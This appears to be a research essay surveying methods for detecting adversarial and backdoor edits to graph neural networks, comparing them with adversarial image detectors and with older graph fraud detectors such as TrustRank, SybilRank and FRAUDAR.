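For example, researchers might test a detector on 40 victim nodes in Cora, adding ten false edges around each one in a separate copy of the graph. They could report that the detector raised 26 false alarms per copy and found an average of seven false edges from an ordinary attack, but only two from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew about the detector. They could also report that the ordinary attack changed the predicted class of 38 victims and the adaptive attack changed 15. From these invented figures, a reader could calculate that precision fell from 21% to 7%, and that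 avoiding the detector reduced the number of successful attacks by more than half.

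## How scarce are graph detection methods, and why?

By December 2026, researchers had published at least ten methods for detecting edits designed to mislead a graph model. A 2021 survey of detectors for adversarial images already covered 30 papers. The size of the gap depends on what counts as detection, because people were searching graphs for spam links and fake accounts long before anyone attacked a graph neural network.

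### What the surveys list

The 2019 review by Xu and colleagues has a separate section on detecting adversarial images, which covers extra classifiers, statistical tests, consistency checks and the attacks that broke them. Its section on defending GNNs is one paragraph long, and adversarial training is the only defence it covers. An early version of EDoG, a graph detection method, was already public by then.

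In 2020, Jin and colleagues listed detection as one of five types of graph defence but described only two examples, the early EDoG and GraphSAC. The expanded survey by Sun and colleagues classifies 41 works as defences and describes five of them as ways to find an attack before training. One of the five, the Jaccard filter, is meant to protect a classifier, and two others seem to be versions of EDoG, which leaves three separate detectors.

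Jin and colleagues also keep a public reading list. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Graph Attack and Defense Papers*, a copy of the list from June 2023, has 34 different defence papers. Judging by the titles, only EDoG and GraphSAC detect tampering, and one other paper detects review spammers. A separate section has eight papers on certificates. But the list leaves out at least five detectors that existed by then, including DeepInsight and DETECTA, so it makes the field look even smaller than it was.

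Recent overviews still concentrate on defences other than detection. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* gives two representative examples. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned-up graph together with the classifier, and GNNGuard gives suspicious edges less weight.

### A count up to December 2026

The figure of ten comes from a search of preprints and surveys, with these rules:

- The data under attack must be a graph or a set of graphs. This excludes *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial images by representing the inner workings of an image classifier as graphs.
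- The researchers must set out to identify altered edges, nodes or graphs, and report how well they did so. A classifier's accuracy after cleaning the graph is not enough.
- They must test the method on tampering designed to mislead a model, and not only on ordinary fraud or anomalies.
- Different versions of a detector count once, under the year of the first version. A paper that proposes several detectors also counts once.

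Backdoor detectors have their own column in the table below, including two not mentioned earlier. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) uses seven measures derived from explanations of a GNN's predictions. Its best F1 scores, which are high only if both precision and the true positive rate are high, ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 across six kinds of attack. *DMGNN* (2024) looks for parts of a graph that would change the model's prediction if altered, and removes those that appear to be triggers.

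| Year | Detectors of altered edges, nodes or graphs | Backdoor detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EDoG | |
| 2019 | KL test, GraphSAC | |
| 2020 | Subgraph-network detector | |
| 2021 | Jensen-Shannon and group tests, DeepInsight | |
| 2022 | DETECTA | Detector based on explanations |
| 2023 | | XGBD |
| 2024 | | *Identifying Backdoored Graphs*, *DMGNN* |
| 2025 | LEO | SimGuard |
| 2026 | Density test for foundation models, CB-RBM | PRAETORIAN |
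| Total | 10 | 6 |

These totals are minimums, since the search will have missed some papers. They also depend heavily on the second rule. At least six purifiers pick out individual edges to delete: the Jaccard filter, Graph Agent Network, GOOD-AT, LLM4RGNN, KCES and TopFeaRe. The LLM4RGNN and Graph Agent Network papers even report how many false edges the methods caught. Counting all six as detectors would raise the total to 16 without the backdoor methods and 22 with them.

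*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 image detectors from 30 papers. The count for graphs at the end of 2021 is six. The image survey covers only attacks on trained classifiers, while the graph count includes poisoning, so the gap might be larger if poisoning were left out.

However, many of the image detectors don't work against an informed attacker. Aldahdooh and colleagues mark 11 of the 34 as circumventable. They also criticise earlier reviews of image defences for paying little attention to detection, so graph researchers aren't alone in neglecting it.

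### Spam links and fake accounts

Detecting malicious structure in graphs is older than detecting adversarial images. Search engines rate a web page partly by the links it receives, so spammers create pages that link to the ones they want to promote. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a way to find this spam nine years before the first attack on a deep image classifier. People check a small set of pages by hand, and the method then passes trust from the good ones along their links. If a page with a trust of 1 links to four others and the method passes on 85% of its trust, each linked page receives about 0.21. Good pages seldom link to spam, so spam receives little trust.

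Social networks have a similar problem with Sybil attacks. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, which also spreads trust from known real users but stops after a few steps. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends. If 1,000 fake accounts have only five friendships with real users, all the trust they receive must come through those five links, however many friendships they form among themselves.

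At the Spanish social network Tuenti, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. By comparison, when staff relied on user reports, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

### How FRAUDAR finds fraud

A fraudster who sells reviews or followers has to create many links from a limited number of accounts, which produces an unusually dense block of accounts and customers. The fraudster can make the accounts look normal by also having them review popular products or follow celebrities, which is known as camouflage. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed *FRAUDAR* to find the dense block despite camouflage.

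For a set $S$ of accounts and products, FRAUDAR's density score is

$$g(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{(i,j)\in E,\ i,j\in S}c_{ij}\Big),\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{1}{\ln(d_j+5)}$$

The number $a_i$ represents how suspicious the user already finds an account or product, and can be zero. $E$ is the set of reviews, and $d_j$ is the number of reviews of product $j$ in the whole graph. Reviews of popular products count for less because many people review them anyway.

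Checking every possible set would take far too long, so FRAUDAR uses a greedy algorithm.

1. Start with all accounts and products.
2. Remove the one whose removal lowers the total weight least.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Return the set that had the highest score along the way.

Suppose three fake accounts each review the same three products, which have no other reviews. As camouflage, they also review a bestseller that has 97 genuine reviews, each from a customer who reviewed nothing else. Each review of a promoted product has weight $1/\ln 8 = 0.481$, and each review of the bestseller has weight $1/\ln 105 = 0.215$. With all $a_i$ at zero, the algorithm first removes the 97 genuine customers, then the bestseller.

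| What remains | Total weight | Number of accounts and products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25.82 | 104 | 0.25 |
| Fake accounts, promoted products and bestseller | 4.97 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Fake accounts and promoted products | 4.33 | 6 | 0.72 |
| The same with one fake account fewer | 2.89 | 5 | 0.58 |

FRAUDAR returns the third set, which is exactly the fraud.

The greedy algorithm always finds a set whose score is at least half the highest possible score, $g^*$. In the best set, every member must contribute at least $g^*$ to the total weight, since otherwise removing it would raise the score. Just before the algorithm removes the first member of that set, this member still contributes at least $g^*$. The algorithm always removes the smallest contributor, so every other remaining member must also contribute at least $g^*$. Adding up these contributions counts each review twice,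 once for the account and once for the product, so the total weight is at least half of $g^*$ times the number of remaining members. The score of the remaining set is therefore at least $g^*/2$.

### The guarantee against camouflage

Fake accounts can't lower the fraudulent block's score by reviewing other products as camouflage. The score includes only reviews inside the block, and their weights depend only on how many reviews the promoted products have. Camouflage would lower the score if the weights depended instead on how many reviews each account had written. A fake account that added 97 camouflage reviews to its original three would then lower the weight of each original review from 0.481 to 0.215.

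Genuine reviews of the promoted products do lower the score, so Hooi and colleagues limit how many there can be. Suppose a fraudster uses $m$ accounts to promote $n$ products, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each product's reviews are fake. No product then has more than $m/\lambda$ reviews. If the set that FRAUDAR returns scores $\hat g$, the number of fake reviews can be at most

$$2(m+n)\,\hat g\,\ln\!\big(m/\lambda+5\big)$$

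With 100 accounts, 50 products, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\hat g=1$, the limit is about 1,600 of the 5,000 possible fake reviews. If there were more fake reviews than that, FRAUDAR would have returned a set with a score above 1.

The guarantee covers density, so the returned set may not be the fraudulent one. A group of enthusiasts who all review the same obscure products could score higher. Hooi and colleagues also tested FRAUDAR on a graph of 1.47 billion Twitter follower links, where it found a block of more than 4,000 accounts. Most of these accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

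### How attacks on GNNs differ from fraud

FRAUDAR looks for dense blocks, so it would miss most attacks on a single node. Links that all meet at one node can never average more than one per node. If Nettack adds five false links to a paper, and every link has a weight of 1, those links and the six papers they join have a density of 5/6, or 0.83 links per paper, compared with 1.95 for Cora as a whole. *EDoG* similarly argues that a few local changes are not obvious enough for traditional Sybil detection methods to find.

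Fraud detection and adversarial example detection also have different targets. A purchased follower is fraudulent whatever model the social network uses, and may have no effect on a GNN. An adversarial edge is harmful because of its effect on a model. In a citation graph, the edge may connect two genuine papers, so that there is no fake account to find.

But the two problems overlap when an attacker injects many nodes. If 50 new accounts all link to the same 20 victims, they form a block of 70 nodes with 1,000 links, or about 14 per node, which a density search would probably find. An attacker can avoid this by using fewer accounts or spreading their links over more victims.

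Attackers can also target fraud detectors. Sun and colleagues' table of 31 defences includes work on Sybil accounts, review spam, recommender systems and malware. The review spam entry is *Robust Detection of Adaptive Spammers by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is also in the reading list. It trains a detector against a mixture of attacks and compares it with FRAUDAR and three other fraud detectors on three sets of Yelp reviews.

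There are many ways to find malicious structure in graphs, but still few methods for finding small edits that someone has chosen for their effect on a GNN.

### How much a later start explains

The first attacks on deep image classifiers date from 2013, and the first on GNNs from 2018. If this later start fully explained why there are fewer detectors for graphs, the two fields should have produced similar numbers of detectors in the same number of years after their first attacks.

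| Time since the first attacks | Papers on image detectors | Papers on graph detectors |
|---|---|---|
| About three and a half years | 7 (May 2017) | 6 (end of 2021) |
| About eight years | 30 (2021) | 10 (December 2026) |

The 2017 figure is the number of papers whose detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, so it may leave out other image detectors of the time, and none of these numbers is exact. Still, graph detection seems to have begun at nearly the same pace as image detection and then fallen behind. Its later start explains much of the early gap but not the current one.

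A larger research community for images could explain the rest, as could technical obstacles such as the dependence between nodes and the lack of clean examples. Nobody seems to have measured how much either one matters.

### No agreed definition of an unnoticeable change

In a 2019 review, Xu and colleagues found no firm consensus on how to define an unnoticeable change to a graph. Jin and colleagues wrote in their review a year later that very few works had studied the question. Sun and colleagues, who also reviewed the field, found no clear discussion of how to set limits on attacks.

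It is less clear that the lack of a good definition of an imperceptible change held back detection. To test a detector, researchers only need a graph and a record of which edges an attack changed, and they have had both since 2018. Image researchers didn't have a good definition either. Most used pixel norms, which match human perception poorly, and still built dozens of detectors.

Jo and colleagues built the detector LEO because they wanted a better measure of unnoticeability. This is the best evidence that more work on defining unnoticeability could have led to more detectors, but it is only one case.

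### A preference for protecting the classifier

Researchers have clearly put more effort into robust training and purification than into detection, which accounts for two of the 34 defence papers in the reading list. We can't infer their reasons from these counts.

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025) study GNNs that detect malicious traffic in a computer network. They chose adversarial training because methods that find and remove suspicious edges often require knowledge of the attack in advance, and may delete legitimate connections that the intrusion detector needs.

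Tampering is also hard to define in the setting Galli and colleagues study. An attacker who controls one computer can disguise its behaviour by opening ordinary connections to random machines. These connections are real, so there is no false record to find. Galli and colleagues instead copy harmless connections, move both ends to machines with very few links, and train the GNN on the result. This improved the GNN's performance under attack by up to 90 percentage points.

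Aldahdooh and colleagues write that some image researchers turned to detection because no defence could classify adversarial images correctly. An image classifier can also reject a suspicious image and process the next one, but a GNN that works on a single large graph can't reject its only input. The obvious response to a suspicious edge is therefore to delete it, which makes the detector part of a purifier.

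That argument fits the number of purifiers, but it is still a conjecture. Graph researchers might also have felt less need for detectors while their other defences seemed to work. If so, interest should have grown after Mujkanovic and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, but the table lists no new detectors of altered edges or nodes for 2023 or 2024.

### Missing data and private systems

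None of the ten methods has a measured detection rate on real attacks against a GNN. The researchers created the attacks themselves by altering citation networks and other graphs or by simulating fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a real Bitcoin network, but only as a demonstration. Galli and colleagues used two well-known datasets of malicious network traffic but had to add the structural attacks.

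However, the lack of real attacks can't explain why images have more detectors than graphs. The image detectors in Aldahdooh and colleagues' survey were also tested on attacks that researchers generated, using standard methods such as FGSM and PGD. Researchers can publish a detector without testing it on real attacks, although this makes it hard to know how well it would work in practice.

Companies may also have graph detectors they don't publish. They have relevant data that others can't see. EDoG's tests include a private company's transaction rules, and two of the paper's six authors worked at eBay. One of the malware studies in Sun and colleagues' survey also uses a private dataset. Companies do run such systems, as Tuenti did with SybilRank, and they have an obvious reason not to tell fraudsters how the systems work.

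None of this shows that companies have unpublished methods for detecting attacks on GNNs. If they did, any published count of detectors would be too low, and outsiders couldn't say by how much.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

The table lists five new graph detectors for 2025 and 2026, two of them for backdoors, up from three in the previous two years, all for backdoors. But even without a systematic search, we found at least nine new papers on detecting adversarial images from 2025 and 2026, so the gap in numbers between graph and image work isn't closing.

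Research on GNN backdoors may be catching up from a very low level. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, called it nascent compared with similar work in computer vision. The survey also noted that existing detectors need the training graphs and the model's parameters. Someone who can only send inputs to another company's model has neither, and so can't use these detectors.

Testing has improved more clearly. All five recent detector papers include attacks adapted to their detectors, as the earlier EDoG paper did. Such tests can change a detector's design. Kumar and Mishra found that checking inputs to the foundation model GFT class by class, or against its codebook, was not enough to stop one kind of attack. They chose a density test across all classes because it still detected that attack with an AUROC of 0.85.

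The new work also draws more on older work on detecting fraud and anomalies. Bayram and Cordy compared CB-RBM with nine other detectors, seven of which came from two existing collections of software for graph anomaly detection. Two of the nine ran out of memory on the large Ethereum graph, so they have results only for Reddit. The comparison included none of the other methods in the count, so it is still unknown whether an earlier detector such as DETECTA would have found the same injected accounts.
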